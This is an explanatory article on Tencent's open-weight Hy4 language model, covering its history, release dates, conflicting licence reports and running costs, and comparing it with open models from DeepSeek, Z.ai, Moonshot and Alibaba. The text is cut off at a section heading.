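# Tencent's Hy4 and China's open-weight AI race

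## Tencent, its AI models and what open weights are

Hy4 is a large language model, a program that reads and writes text. The Chinese internet company Tencent launched it in November 2026 and put the trained model online for anyone to download, as DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers had already done with theirs. Tencent told investors in its third-quarter results, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026), that Hy4 had reached the level of China's top models. In June, the company was still answering complaints that it was slow in AI.

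Tencent was founded in 1998 and is based in Shenzhen. Its best-known product is WeChat, an app that people in China use for messages, short videos, payments and shopping. WeChat and its mainland version, Weixin, together had 1.449 billion monthly active accounts at the end of September 2026. Tencent is also the world's largest game publisher, according to Morningstar's company profile *Tencent Holdings Ltd*, and it owns stakes in other Chinese internet firms such as PDD and Kuaishou.

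Most of Tencent's revenue comes from businesses that existed long before Hy4. The company took in 207.3 billion yuan (about $31 billion) between July and September 2026. Games brought in 66.5 billion yuan of that, or nearly a third, mostly from players in China. Advertising accounted for 21%. Another 31% came from a segment that combines financial services, such as payments and consumer loans, with business services, such as cloud computing (renting out computers and software over the internet). Cloud revenue grew 35% in a year, which Tencent attributes partly to demand for AI services.

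Tencent does not report separately what the Hy models earn, but its accounts give an idea of their cost. Adjusted operating profit was 68.1 billion yuan, and Tencent calculates that it would have been 83.3 billion without the new AI products, a difference of about 15 billion yuan in one quarter. Its older businesses are therefore paying for Hy4 for now. Capital spending, which includes data centres and computing equipment, rose to 81.4 billion yuan from 13.0 billion a year earlier. Telecompaper's *Tencent Q3 revenues rise 8% as AI spending drives free cash flow* reported that AI spending also pushed free cash flow, the cash left over after such investment, below zero.

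### Weights, training and access

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are often shorter than a word. Tencent's 2024 model Hunyuan-Large had a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each about three characters long on average, according to the technical paper *Hunyuan-Large* (2024). A model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The calculation depends on numbers called weights, or parameters, and today's large models have hundreds of billions of them.

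A model's weights start as random values. During pre-training, the main training run, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Tencent pre-trained Hunyuan-Large on 7 trillion tokens, of which nearly 1.5 trillion were synthetic, meaning that other models had written the text.

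Pre-training produces a model that can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user asks. To fix this, developers use post-training, in which they give the model examples of good answers to imitate and apply reinforcement learning, where the model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well. Two versions of Hy3, the model before Hy4, show how much post-training can change a model. The preview of April 2026 and the finished version of July have the same size and internal layout, but between the two releases Tencent gathered feedback from more than 50 products and expanded the post-training, using better data. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software bugs, rose from 74.4% to 78%. The rate of hallucination, or made-up facts, fell from 12.5% to 5.4% in Tencent's internal tests, which outsiders cannot verify.

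Most people who use a model never handle its weights. They type into a chatbot, or they write software that calls an API (application programming interface), which lets the software send text to a model on a company's servers and get text back. The company charges per token. A model that can be used only in these ways is closed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude 4 as an example. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights as files. Hy3's weights take up 598 gigabytes, according to the programmer Willison (2026) in *Introducing Hy4 Preview*. This matches the model's 295 billion parameters, plus 3.8 billion in an auxiliary layer, at two bytes each.

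Developers who download a model's weights can keep using it after a hosting company withdraws it. Doubleword, which runs open-weight models on its servers for paying customers, offered Hy3 through an API until 30 October 2026, when it switched the model off and recommended one of DeepSeek's instead, according to the notice on its *Hy3-FP8* page. Developers whose products relied on that API had to find another host or adapt their products to a different model. API customers had also been limited to the version Doubleword chose to serve, which was compressed and could read 131,000 tokens at a time, compared with 256,000 for Tencent's original.

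The downloader can also change the model. Tencent publishes guides for fine-tuning Hy3 (training it further on one's own examples), doing more reinforcement learning and compressing it to fit smaller machines. A hospital could fine-tune it on patient records without the records leaving the building. Some sellers of closed models also allow fine-tuning, as OpenAI does with GPT-5, but the altered model stays on the seller's servers and lasts only as long as the seller keeps it running. The downloader also sees more of what the model does than an API user, who usually gets the chosen words and little else. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only if outsiders have everything they need to run it on any input and read the full set of probabilities it computes.

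Tencent recommends running the full Hy3 model on eight graphics processors with especially large memory, which is more hardware than a hobbyist is likely to have. Many people therefore still use open-weight models through an API. Unlike customers of a closed model, they can switch to another provider of the same model, because any company with the hardware can host the weights.

### Open weights and open source

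Tencent says it has "open-sourced" Hy3, and the press tends to use the same term. AsiaOne's report on the preview of Hy4, for example, is headlined *Tencent releases new open-source AI model for coding, research tasks* (2026). The term comes from software, where it refers to source code, the instructions that programmers write and that anyone can use to rebuild the program. Weights are more like the finished program. Anyone who has them can run and modify them, but can't reproduce them without the training data and code, which developers seldom publish. For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) prefers "open-weight" for most models that people call open source.

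According to *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a model is open source only if its licence lets anyone use, study, modify and share it for any purpose, though experts still disagree about how much of the data and code must also be public. The Open Source Initiative, the body behind the standard definition for software, has issued a definition for AI that requires much more than the weights. Hy3 meets the licence requirement because Tencent released it under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence. It falls short on training data, because the download page offers the weights and tools for further training but not the text the model learned from. Tencent also released Hunyuan-Large's code and weights without its training data, which the model's paper describes as mainly Chinese and English text filtered for quality and toxicity.

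How much the missing data matters depends on what someone wants to do with the model. A researcher checking whether a model had already seen the questions in a test needs the training data, and the weights are a poor substitute. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that for someone who wants to put the model to a new use, the weights matter most. They are also the one component that a developer cannot take back. A company can open a closed model at any time, but it cannot close the model again once others have copied the weights.

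### Hunyuan before Hy4

Tencent's first large language model was closed. The company presented it in September 2023 as Hunyuan, a Chinese term that Tencent said means the origin of all things. Chinese businesses could use it through an API on Tencent's cloud. The model had more than 100 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. It came several months after the first AI products from Alibaba and the search company Baidu, as TechNode noted in *Tencent launches Hunyuan large language model* (2023). Hunyuan became the name of the whole model family and the team that builds it, although Tencent has mostly shortened it to "Hy" since 2026.

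Tencent then released the weights of Hunyuan-Large in November 2024 under its own licence, in both pre-trained and post-trained versions. The model used a mixture-of-experts design, with 52 billion of its 389 billion parameters active for any one token. By Tencent's own measurements, it beat the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model, and roughly matched the 405-billion-parameter version. Tencent's chatbot, Yuanbao, had instead been running since February 2024 on a larger Hunyuan model with about a trillion parameters, which the paper *Hunyuan-Large* describes as closed.

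Then DeepSeek, a much smaller Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025 and drew attention around the world. R1 is a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering, and its weights were open. In February, Tencent began letting selected Yuanbao users choose between DeepSeek and Tencent's own reasoning model. Fortune reported that Tencent was also testing DeepSeek in WeChat's search. Tencent presented the two models in Yuanbao as complementary, but it would have had little reason to offer a competitor's model in its main chatbot if it had fully trusted its own. Baidu and the carmaker BYD also announced, within days of each other, that they would build DeepSeek into their products.

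Tencent made a larger change in December 2025, when it hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist. Yao, born in 1998, was known for ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning about a task and acting on it, for example by calling a tool, and then corrects its plan based on the result. Many of today's AI agents work this way. At OpenAI he had contributed to Operator and Deep Research, two early agent products. Tencent had courted him for more than a year, according to *执掌腾讯AI的姚顺雨，坐到了马化腾旁边* (零态LT, 2026). He reports directly to Tencent's president, Martin Lau, and took charge of the departments that build its language models and its computing systems for AI.

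Tencent has confirmed that it rebuilt its pre-training and reinforcement learning systems under Yao. The date usually given for this, February 2026, is less certain because it comes from an unofficial website, *Hy3 Preview*. According to the site, Tencent took down the old systems that month and began training on the new ones six weeks later. If that is right, the first model was ready remarkably fast, since Tencent released the weights of Hy3 preview on 23 April.

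Yao also threw out large amounts of training data that he considered useless, worked on the quality of the rest, and had the model developed jointly with Yuanbao, according to 郑 (2026), in *姚顺雨之后，又一名前OpenAI研究员加入腾讯*. The team had cared a great deal about its place in outside rankings, but now made users' experience its goal. In June, Yao publicly criticised the Chinese industry's fixation on leaderboards at a Tencent conference. Zheng and Liao report in *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism, Calling AI a ‘Long-Term Game’* that he answered the charge that Tencent had fallen behind by calling AI "a long-term game".

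Tencent's *Hy3 preview* describes the April model as the first from the rebuilt systems and the strongest the company had shipped. It had 295 billion parameters, fewer than Hunyuan-Large, and was far cheaper to run for its size because only 21 billion were active at a time. The finished Hy3 came out in July. Tencent had 270 experts grade its answers to tasks from their own work without knowing which model had written them, and Hy3 averaged 2.67 points out of 4, against 2.51 for GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The margin is small, and Tencent ran the test itself. Unlike in 2024, Tencent was now publishing weights that its own products also used. Also in July, it merged its language model department with the one for multimodal models, which handle images and video as well as text, according to Yicai's *Tencent Is Reshaping Hunyuan’s Multimodal AI Team, Source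 Says*.

By the time of Hy4, Tencent had been releasing weights for about two years, and not only for language models. Its open models for generating 3D objects, the first of which also date from November 2024, had passed three million downloads a year later, by Tencent's count. Tencent had qualified its claims for earlier language models. It called Hunyuan-Large the best open model of similar scale, and wrote that Hy3 rivalled leading open models two to five times as large. In November 2026 it dropped such qualifications and placed Hy4 at the top level in China among models of any size, with open or closed weights. The first result it cited was first place among Chinese models on a leaderboard called Agent Arena, five months after Yao had complained about the industry's love of leaderboards.

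## What Tencent released, when and under which licences

Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November 2026 and called it one of the world's leading open-source models, but nobody outside the company could download it until Tencent released the weights on 20 November. The company had already released the weights of an early version, Hy4 preview, in August, and of the smaller Hy4 flash two days before those of Hy4. The licence changed over the course of these releases, and published accounts of Hy4's licence conflict.

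### From the preview to the final model

Tencent released Hy4 preview and its weights together on 28 August 2026. Developers could download the weights from Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models, or from three Chinese sites. The model was also available in Tencent's products, including the chatbot Yuanbao, the office assistant WorkBuddy and the programming assistant CodeBuddy. The preview was already the same size as the final Hy4, with 770 billion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token.

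On the download page, Tencent called the preview an early version and said it spent too long reasoning about complex tasks and tended to check its own work too often. Tencent wrote that it preferred to release early and hear about problems, as it had done with Hy3 preview in April.

Tencent's choice of open weights for this generation was therefore clear by the end of August. It had opened both versions of Hy3, when it could have opened only the preview, and at the November launch it promised to do the same with Hy4.

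According to 财经网's *腾讯混元发布新一代大语言模型 Hy4* (2026), Hy4 was available on launch day in WorkBuddy, CodeBuddy, Yuanbao and several other Tencent products, and through an API on TokenHub, the company's cloud platform for AI models. Programmers could also use it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Tencent planned to add it later to other products, including the messaging app QQ and the game Honor of Kings. In its English announcement, Tencent promised the weights "in the coming days", but in the Chinese one it said only that they would come soon. The next day, Radar Digital's *Tencent Hy4* (2026) noted that they were not yet available.

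Hy4's weights remained unavailable for 16 days, making it a closed model during that time. At launch, Tencent nevertheless reported that finance professionals had ranked Hy4 first among open-source models when grading answers in a test Tencent had helped run.

Demand for Hy4 rose so fast that WorkBuddy users hit usage limits, DoNews' *腾讯Hy4* reported on 6 November. Tencent said it had expanded capacity tenfold and advised anyone still affected to switch to Hy3 or come back at a quieter time. Other companies could have served some of the demand if the weights had been public.

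Tencent launched Hy4 flash on 16 November, through TokenHub and some of its own products, and published the weights on 18 November. The model has about 220 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, and Tencent recommends it for everyday office work. On 18 November the Hy team also said it was preparing to open the other Hy4 models, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯Hy4 flash正式开源* (2026).

Tencent released the flagship's weights two days later, on 20 November, with a system card, a document that covers safety tests and known risks. The team scheduled a two-hour public question session for 21 November, Beijing time, on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run language models on their own hardware.

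Once the flagship was out, Tencent said that all its Hunyuan language models were now open, according to 钛媒体's *腾讯混元正式开源Hy4*. It named Hy3 preview, Hy3, Hy4 preview, Hy4 and Hy4 flash. The list starts in April 2026 and does not include the closed Hunyuan models of 2023 and 2024.

### What developers can download

Tencent published Hy4 in three versions, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026). Most developers will want the instruct model, which has had post-training. The FP8 version is the same model compressed by storing most weights in one byte instead of two. For 770 billion parameters, that reduces the files from roughly 1.5 terabytes to a little under 800 gigabytes. The base model has had only pre-training and suits developers who want to do the post-training themselves. Flash came in the same three versions. Tencent had listed only the instruct model and its FP8 version for the preview,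 so the November releases gave outside developers a base model as well.

On 26 November, TechNode's *Tencent brings Hy4 flash to desktop computers with quantized model release* (2026) reported another set of files, for desktop computers. They contain flash at several levels of compression, the smallest of which takes up about 126 gibibytes instead of 410. That is still about twice the memory of a 64-gigabyte Mac mini, so the software reads parts of the model from disk as needed. Tencent measured about 17 tokens per second on such a machine. For its first two days, flash had run only on Tencent's servers.

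Tencent also supplies instructions for running the models with vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models. For the preview, it gives the complete commands, which spread the FP8 version over eight graphics processors. The preview also has a fine-tuning guide, and TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) mentions fine-tuning resources for the final Hy4.

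The published material does not include the training data or the pre-training code. The preview's page says Tencent used more training data than before, but not how much or where the text came from.

The page also does not link to a technical report on Hy4. It links to two research papers, one on DeepSeek-V3.2 and one on IndexCache, a method Hy4 uses to save computation. The papers explain parts of Hy4's design but not how Tencent trained it. Tencent disclosed more in 2024, when its paper on Hunyuan-Large gave the number of training tokens and the share of synthetic text. There is no comparable source for how much of Hy4's training text other models generated.

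### From the community licence to Apache 2.0, and perhaps back

The right to build a business on a downloaded model depends on its licence, in which the developer sets out who may use the files and for what. Tencent's earlier licences excluded whole countries. In January 2025, Tencent released Hunyuan3D 2.0, which generates 3D objects, under a community licence that "does not apply in the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea". Tencent put the same exclusion at the top of its licence for the image generator HunyuanImage 3.0 in September 2025. Anyone who uses, copies or modifies any part of HunyuanImage 3.0 is treated as accepting that licence. ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalogue of software licences, classifies the Hunyuan3D 2.0 licence as "source-available" rather than open source.

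Tencent moved its language models away from such terms during 2026. When it published Hy3 preview in April, it listed the licence on Hugging Face as "other", the site's label for any licence outside its standard list. It released the finished Hy3 under Apache 2.0 in July and Hy4 preview under the same licence in August.

Unlike the community licence, Apache 2.0 applies worldwide, so a company in Seoul has the same rights as one in Shenzhen. Those rights are free and permanent, and users may change the model and sell what they make from it. The licence doesn't limit the size of the user's business or forbid training other models on the outputs, both restrictions that some AI developers include in their own licences. It also covers any of the developer's patents that the released work would otherwise infringe, but users lose that protection if they sue anyone claiming that the work infringes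 their own patents.

The licence's duties are light and mostly fall on people who pass the files on. They have to include a copy of the licence, keep the existing copyright notices and mark the files they have changed. The licence gives no right to use Tencent's trademarks and no warranty, so a customer who loses money because of a wrong answer generally can't rely on it to recover the loss from Tencent.

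Flash has a different licence, which TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026) calls the "Tencent Hy License". According to 凤凰网, it lets developers deploy and fine-tune the model and build applications with it, which are the main things most companies would want to do. Neither outlet mentions a list of excluded countries, but a short news item could easily leave one out. The licence also has a different name from the 2025 community licence, so it is unclear whether the old exclusion still applies.

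Reports conflict over the licence for Hy4, the flagship. TechNode, citing Tencent's GitHub page, reports that Hy4 is available under Apache 2.0. Local Model Watch, a Japanese site that tracks open-weight models, lists the base version under "tencent-hy-license" in *Tencent Hy4 マルチモーダルMoEモデルの公開* (2026). The site's information came from Tencent's official Hugging Face account, and its own software fills in the licence field.

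The two could both be right if Tencent put the base and instruct versions under different licences, but that would be an odd choice. There is also some evidence for the Japanese listing. Local Model Watch's *Tencent Hy4-flashシリーズ公開* (2026) gives the same licence for the base version of flash, in agreement with TechNode and 凤凰网. The site's articles on both models also have a section on measurements it skipped for licensing reasons. Apache 2.0 would not have prevented any measurements, although the site may be cautious about licences it doesn't know well. TechNode may have carried the licence over from the preview. The Tencent Hy License looks more likely for the base version, and the licence of the instruct version remains uncertain. Developers should go by the licence file that comes with the exact version they download, and keep a copy of it.

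### A German company as a test case

Suppose a company in Munich wants to charge law firms a monthly fee for software that summarises contracts and answers questions about them. It would run the model on its own servers. Whether Tencent's terms allow this depends on which model it picks. The table also includes the two older models, which would be useless for contracts, because they show how much the terms have changed for a European buyer.

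| Model | Weights released | Licence | May the company sell its product in Germany? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan3D 2.0 | January 2025 | Tencent community licence | Not under this licence |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | September 2025 | Tencent community licence | Not under this licence |
| Hy3 | July 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Hy4 preview | 28 August 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Hy4 flash | 18 November 2026 | Tencent Hy License | Only if the licence covers the EU |
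| Hy4 | 20 November 2026 | Apache 2.0 (TechNode); Tencent Hy License for the base version (Local Model Watch) | Yes under Apache 2.0; otherwise as for flash |

The company could start at once with Hy3 or the preview. Its customers would use the software over the internet and never receive the weights, so even the duty to include the licence text would hardly matter. But if a law firm insisted on keeping its contracts in the building and bought a server with the model installed, the company would be passing on the files. It would then have to include the licence and notices and mark any files it had changed.

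Flash would be cheaper to run, but the company's lawyers would first need to check whether the Tencent Hy License limits where the model can be used. If it excludes the EU, as the older licence did, the company would need a separate agreement with Tencent. The same applies to Hy4 if Local Model Watch's listing also holds for the instruct version.

The preview is the safe choice in the meantime, since Tencent cannot withdraw the Apache licence from people who keep to its terms. But it is a weaker model, with a hallucination rate of 12.95% in Tencent's internal tests, against 7.2% for the final Hy4. A made-up clause in a contract summary could be expensive. The preview also cannot read images, so the company would need another program to turn scanned contracts into text.

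The company could also pay to use Hy4 through an API instead of running the weights itself. Its rights would then come from its contract with the API provider, and the text of its customers' contracts would go to that provider's servers. In either case, the licence covers only what Tencent allows, and European data protection and AI rules also apply to the product, whichever model it uses.

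## The field Tencent entered: DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba

The company in Munich could also avoid Tencent. By November 2026, four other Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Moonshot and Alibaba, had published the weights of very large general-purpose models. In announcing its finance test results, Tencent compared Hy4 with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. It published no score for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, which has about three times as many parameters as Hy4 and whose weights had been online since August.

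### DeepSeek

When Hy4 came out, DeepSeek had not yet released a successor to its flagship, V4-Pro. V4-Pro was the largest model DeepSeek had published, with 1.6 trillion parameters, about twice as many as Hy4. According to DeepSeek's model card, it uses 49 billion parameters for each token, the same number as Hy4. DeepSeek first released V4-Pro as a preview, then replaced it in August with the official release described in NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*.

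Only a month later, DeepSeek began to phase out V4-Pro. On 10 September it launched V4.1-Flash, the smallest model of a new family, and DeepSeek (2026) wrote that it had beaten V4-Pro on performance, cost and speed in tests by several parties. From 14 September, requests for V4-Pro through DeepSeek's API would go to V4.1-Flash, at the lower price, until V4.1-Pro was ready. Most customers probably welcomed a better and cheaper model, but a company that had built its product around V4-Pro and wanted to keep it would have had to run the weights itself or find another host.

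V4.1-Flash is still a very large model, with 552 billion parameters. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists another 196 billion in a separate memory for short sequences of tokens, so anyone who downloads the model has to store almost as many parameters as for Hy4. Running it takes much less computation, because it uses only 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. This suits agents, which repeatedly read the same long files and instructions but write comparatively little. DeepSeek published the weights under the permissive MIT licence, which, like Apache 2.0, allows commercial use. An update in October brought the model closer to the frontier, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry*.

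On 8 November, 凤凰网 carried a report that DeepSeek had begun testing V4.1-Pro on some of its users. The main evidence came from a developer of LobeHub, an app for working with agents, who keeps a private set of 50 tasks. V4-Pro's August version had passed 24 of them, while the model DeepSeek was now serving as V4-Pro passed 32. The report concluded that this model was V4.1-Pro. But DeepSeek had said in September that it would send V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash, so the developer may have tested Flash instead. V4.1-Pro had no release date at that point, and its weights were not available.

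DeepSeek earns money by running its models for others. Its off-peak API price for V4.1-Flash is $0.15 per million tokens of new input and $0.60 per million tokens of output, according to Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*. Input that DeepSeek has already processed and still holds in a cache costs $0.003 per million tokens. All three prices double at peak times. Because other companies can host the same weights, DeepSeek cannot charge much more than it would cost a competitor to serve them. But it can lower its own costs, and the new design does so by cutting the cache's use of fast memory to a quarter, and of disk space to an eighth, of what it was before.

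DeepSeek has also turned to investors. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续*, writes that the company closed its first funding round in June. According to later market reports, it was seeking another 50 billion yuan (about $7.5 billion), at a valuation of roughly 500 billion yuan before the new money, and considering a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. As of 10 September, DeepSeek had not commented publicly on the new round or the listing.

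### Moonshot and Z.ai

Of the four companies, Moonshot has published the largest model, Kimi K3. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, according to its model card. Moonshot announced it in July and described it as the first open model in the three-trillion-parameter class. At one byte per parameter, its weights would take up 2.8 terabytes, compared with just under 800 gigabytes for Hy4.

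K3.1 Pro followed on 23 October. According to Kimi, Moonshot started from K3 and put much more computing power into post-training, including reinforcement learning on tasks from hundreds of fields. The new model should therefore be the same size as K3. From the first day, Moonshot sold it through its chatbot, the office agent Kimi Work, the programming tool Kimi Code and an API, along with a version that runs two to three times as fast. It promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release on 5 November, one day after Tencent launched Hy4. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that Moonshot had cut back on hacking data before it published the weights.

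Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is closer to Hy4 in size, with 753 billion parameters. Z.ai also reused a base model, the one from GLM-5.2, and the model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to post-training. The card does not give the number of active parameters. Digital Applied (2026), a weaker source, gives 40 billion for GLM-5, the first model in the series, and GLM-5.3 probably has about the same number.

Z.ai temporarily withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai also published a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, with about 320 billion parameters. It first offered Flash anonymously, as "Ox Alpha", on OpenRouter and other platforms, where the model quickly became popular.

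By 2 September, Flash had 441,000 downloads and the full model had 94,000, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, an article on an Italian technology site. The full model has since reached 410,000 downloads in a month. Downloads are a rough measure because one company's servers can fetch the same files many times. Still, the early gap is unsurprising, since far more people own a machine that can run the smaller model.

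Like DeepSeek, Z.ai charges for access to its models through an API. GLM-5.3's licence gives that business some protection. It follows the MIT text almost word for word but adds a condition for companies that let third parties run or fine-tune the model as a service. The condition would not apply to a hospital that runs GLM-5.3 for its own doctors.

### Alibaba and ByteDance

Alibaba began publishing Qwen weights in August 2023, fifteen months before Tencent first published the weights of a language model. It is also the rival most like Tencent, because both are large internet companies with their own clouds and many existing customers for their AI. When developers questioned Tencent's team on Reddit after Hy4's release, they compared Hunyuan with Qwen and Kimi.

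For a long time, though, Alibaba kept its best and largest Qwen models, the Max line, behind an API, so developers could not download them. noze's *Qwen3.8-Max* lists four closed Max releases between September 2025 and July 2026. Later in that period, the Qwen models Alibaba did publish were small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

Several Qwen executives resigned in early 2026, including Lin Junyang, who had led development of Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.5. Their departure raised concern that Alibaba would turn away from open models. But on 3 August Alibaba launched its top model, Qwen3.8-Max, and planned to publish the weights the following week. Quartz (2026) noted that Alibaba had not previously published the weights of a model of this scale.

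Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. Before the weights came out, noze treated the active count as an outside estimate because Alibaba had not disclosed it. Alibaba then confirmed the figure by publishing the weights as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, a name that appears in eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*.

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max under a new licence instead of Apache 2.0, which it had used for earlier open models. The new licence sets a $50 million revenue threshold for businesses that compete with Alibaba in hosting models or selling coding assistants, according to Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026). Forkast infers that Alibaba is trying to bring users onto its platform, and the restriction does fall on the companies most likely to take customers from Alibaba's cloud. A much smaller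 model released alongside Qwen3.8-Max, with 27 billion parameters, still has the Apache licence.

Alibaba sells access to Qwen3.8-Max through its cloud and through QwenWork, a subscription product that was free in China during a test period. The API costs $2 per million tokens of new input, $0.25 for cached input and $6 for output, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. A long programming job in which an agent rereads 10 million cached tokens, takes in 1 million new ones and writes 200,000 would cost $5.70 with Qwen3.8-Max. With DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, it would cost 30 cents off-peak and 60 cents at peak times. In practice, the two models would not use the same number of tokens, and a buyer might pay more for better work. But a company that runs thousands of such jobs a day would find it hard to ignore a price 9.5 to 19 times higher.

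ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the other large Chinese company in this market. Its policy in 2025 resembled Alibaba's at the time. It sold its strongest Doubao models only through its own apps and cloud, and published the weights of smaller ones. If ByteDance has kept that policy, it has differed from Alibaba's since Alibaba's decision of August 2026, and Tencent's policy is now like Alibaba's.

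Reports of ByteDance's plans vary because outsiders cannot count the parameters of a closed model. One developer in the Reddit session said ByteDance and Kimi seemed to be moving towards three or even five trillion parameters, and asked why Tencent had stopped at around 700 billion. Yicai Global reported in *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* (2026) that both companies were pushing towards one trillion. That figure must be too low for Kimi, since K3 had passed it in July. Tencent's team replied to the developer that Hy3 and Hy4 had already shown that smaller models could beat larger ones and cost less. The team also said it planned to train larger models, so it does not seem to regard Hy4's size as ideal.

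### Who may host the models

The table shows what each company offered in November. Hy4 is included for comparison.

| Developer and model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Licence | Is the company's strongest model downloadable? | How the company earns money from its models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | MIT | See V4.1-Flash | API, until it began redirecting requests in September |
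| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in memory | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing | MIT | Yes among released models; V4.1-Pro was unreleased on 8 November | API |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | Probably about 40 billion | Own licence, close to MIT | Yes, after a delay | API |
| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion, as in K3 | 104 billion, as in K3 | Own licence for K3 | Yes, since early November | API, office and programming tools |
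| Alibaba Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | Own licence with a revenue threshold | Yes, since August | Cloud API, QwenWork subscriptions |
| Tencent Hy4 | 770 billion | 49 billion | Reports conflict | Yes, since 20 November | Cloud API, office and programming assistants |

Publishing a flagship model's weights was normal by the time Tencent did it, and so was selling the model first. Alibaba planned to release weights about a week after launch, Moonshot took nearly two weeks and Tencent took 16 days. During that time, the developer decides who else can sell the model, and most early demand goes to its own products. DeepSeek, by contrast, released the weights of V4.1-Flash at launch.

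The companies differ more in what they let other businesses do with the files. DeepSeek lets anyone host its largest model and charge for it. Alibaba and Z.ai set conditions for hosting companies in the licences of their flagships, but released smaller models under Apache 2.0 and MIT, apparently seeing little to lose there. The conditions are not aimed mainly at developers who want to build a product on one of these models, like the company in Munich, though they might cover a product that gives its customers direct access to the model.

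Reports conflict on Hy4's licence. If the flagship were under Apache 2.0, Tencent would have restricted the smaller Hy4 flash but not the large model, the reverse of what Alibaba and Z.ai did. A company might do that if it expected most of its sales to come from the cheaper model, but it would be unusual. That makes the Japanese listing of Hy4 under the Tencent Hy License a little more believable.

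### Tencent's stake in DeepSeek

Tencent also owns part of DeepSeek, one of its main rivals. 刘 reports that Tencent invested about 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) in DeepSeek's first funding round, more than any other outside investor. That is about two-thirds of what the new AI products cost Tencent in adjusted operating profit between July and September.

Tencent and DeepSeek also work together. DeepSeek named Tencent's office assistant WorkBuddy, which includes CodeBuddy, as an official partner for V4.1-Flash. Tencent advertised the launch as a Tencent exclusive in China and offered users a two-week discount. It had released Hy4 preview in the same products 13 days earlier. On social media, Tencent's AI account called DeepSeek's model very solid and said Tencent had its own models, "but open source beats private".

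Tencent can therefore gain when its customers prefer DeepSeek. Those customers stay in WorkBuddy, and Tencent's shares in DeepSeek should become more valuable if DeepSeek grows. Hy4 also uses DeepSeek's published method for sparse attention, which reduces the computation needed to process long texts.

Despite the stake, Tencent still has reasons to have its own model. It does not set DeepSeek's prices or decide when DeepSeek retires a model. DeepSeek is also developing software for agents, called Harness, and trained V4.1-Flash specifically to work with it. The head of the Harness team advertised about 150 engineering jobs in September. If Harness becomes a finished office product, it could compete with WorkBuddy for users, and Tencent would not want to depend on DeepSeek's model then.

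### What counts as entering the field

Tencent first published a language model's weights in November 2024, with Hunyuan-Large, so by that measure it entered the open-weight field before Hy3 or Hy4. Hy3 marks its entry only if entry requires a standard permissive licence, which Tencent adopted for its main language models with Hy3 in July 2026.

It is harder to say when Tencent first had a competitive model. Hunyuan-Large is arguably a candidate, based on Tencent's own comparison with Llama 3.1, but within months Tencent was offering DeepSeek's R1 in its chatbot. Hy3 had only a narrow lead over GLM-5.1 in Tencent's blind evaluation, and Tencent's broader claim was more about efficiency than being the best.

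The case for Hy4 is stronger because Tencent tested it against its rivals' recent models and no longer qualified its claim by size. If those results hold up, Hy4 is the first Tencent language model clearly among the leading open ones. However, the published finance comparison left out Qwen3.8-Max, and V4.1-Pro was not yet out.

Entry could also mean that many outside developers use a company's weights. By its own download count, Tencent had reached that point by late 2025 with its models for 3D objects. There is no similar evidence for Hy4, whose weights had been online for only two weeks at the start of December. The early rush in WorkBuddy came before anyone could download the model, so it is evidence of demand in Tencent's own products, not of how many developers will build on the weights.

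## How Hy4 is built and what it costs to run

The cost of running Hy4 will partly determine how many outside developers build on it. For a model of its size, Hy4 needs little computation but a great deal of memory. Tencent described the design in August on the download page for Hy4 preview. The final Hy4 also accepts images and video, according to 凤凰网, but it is the same size as the preview, and its language part probably has the same layout.

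### Eight experts out of 256

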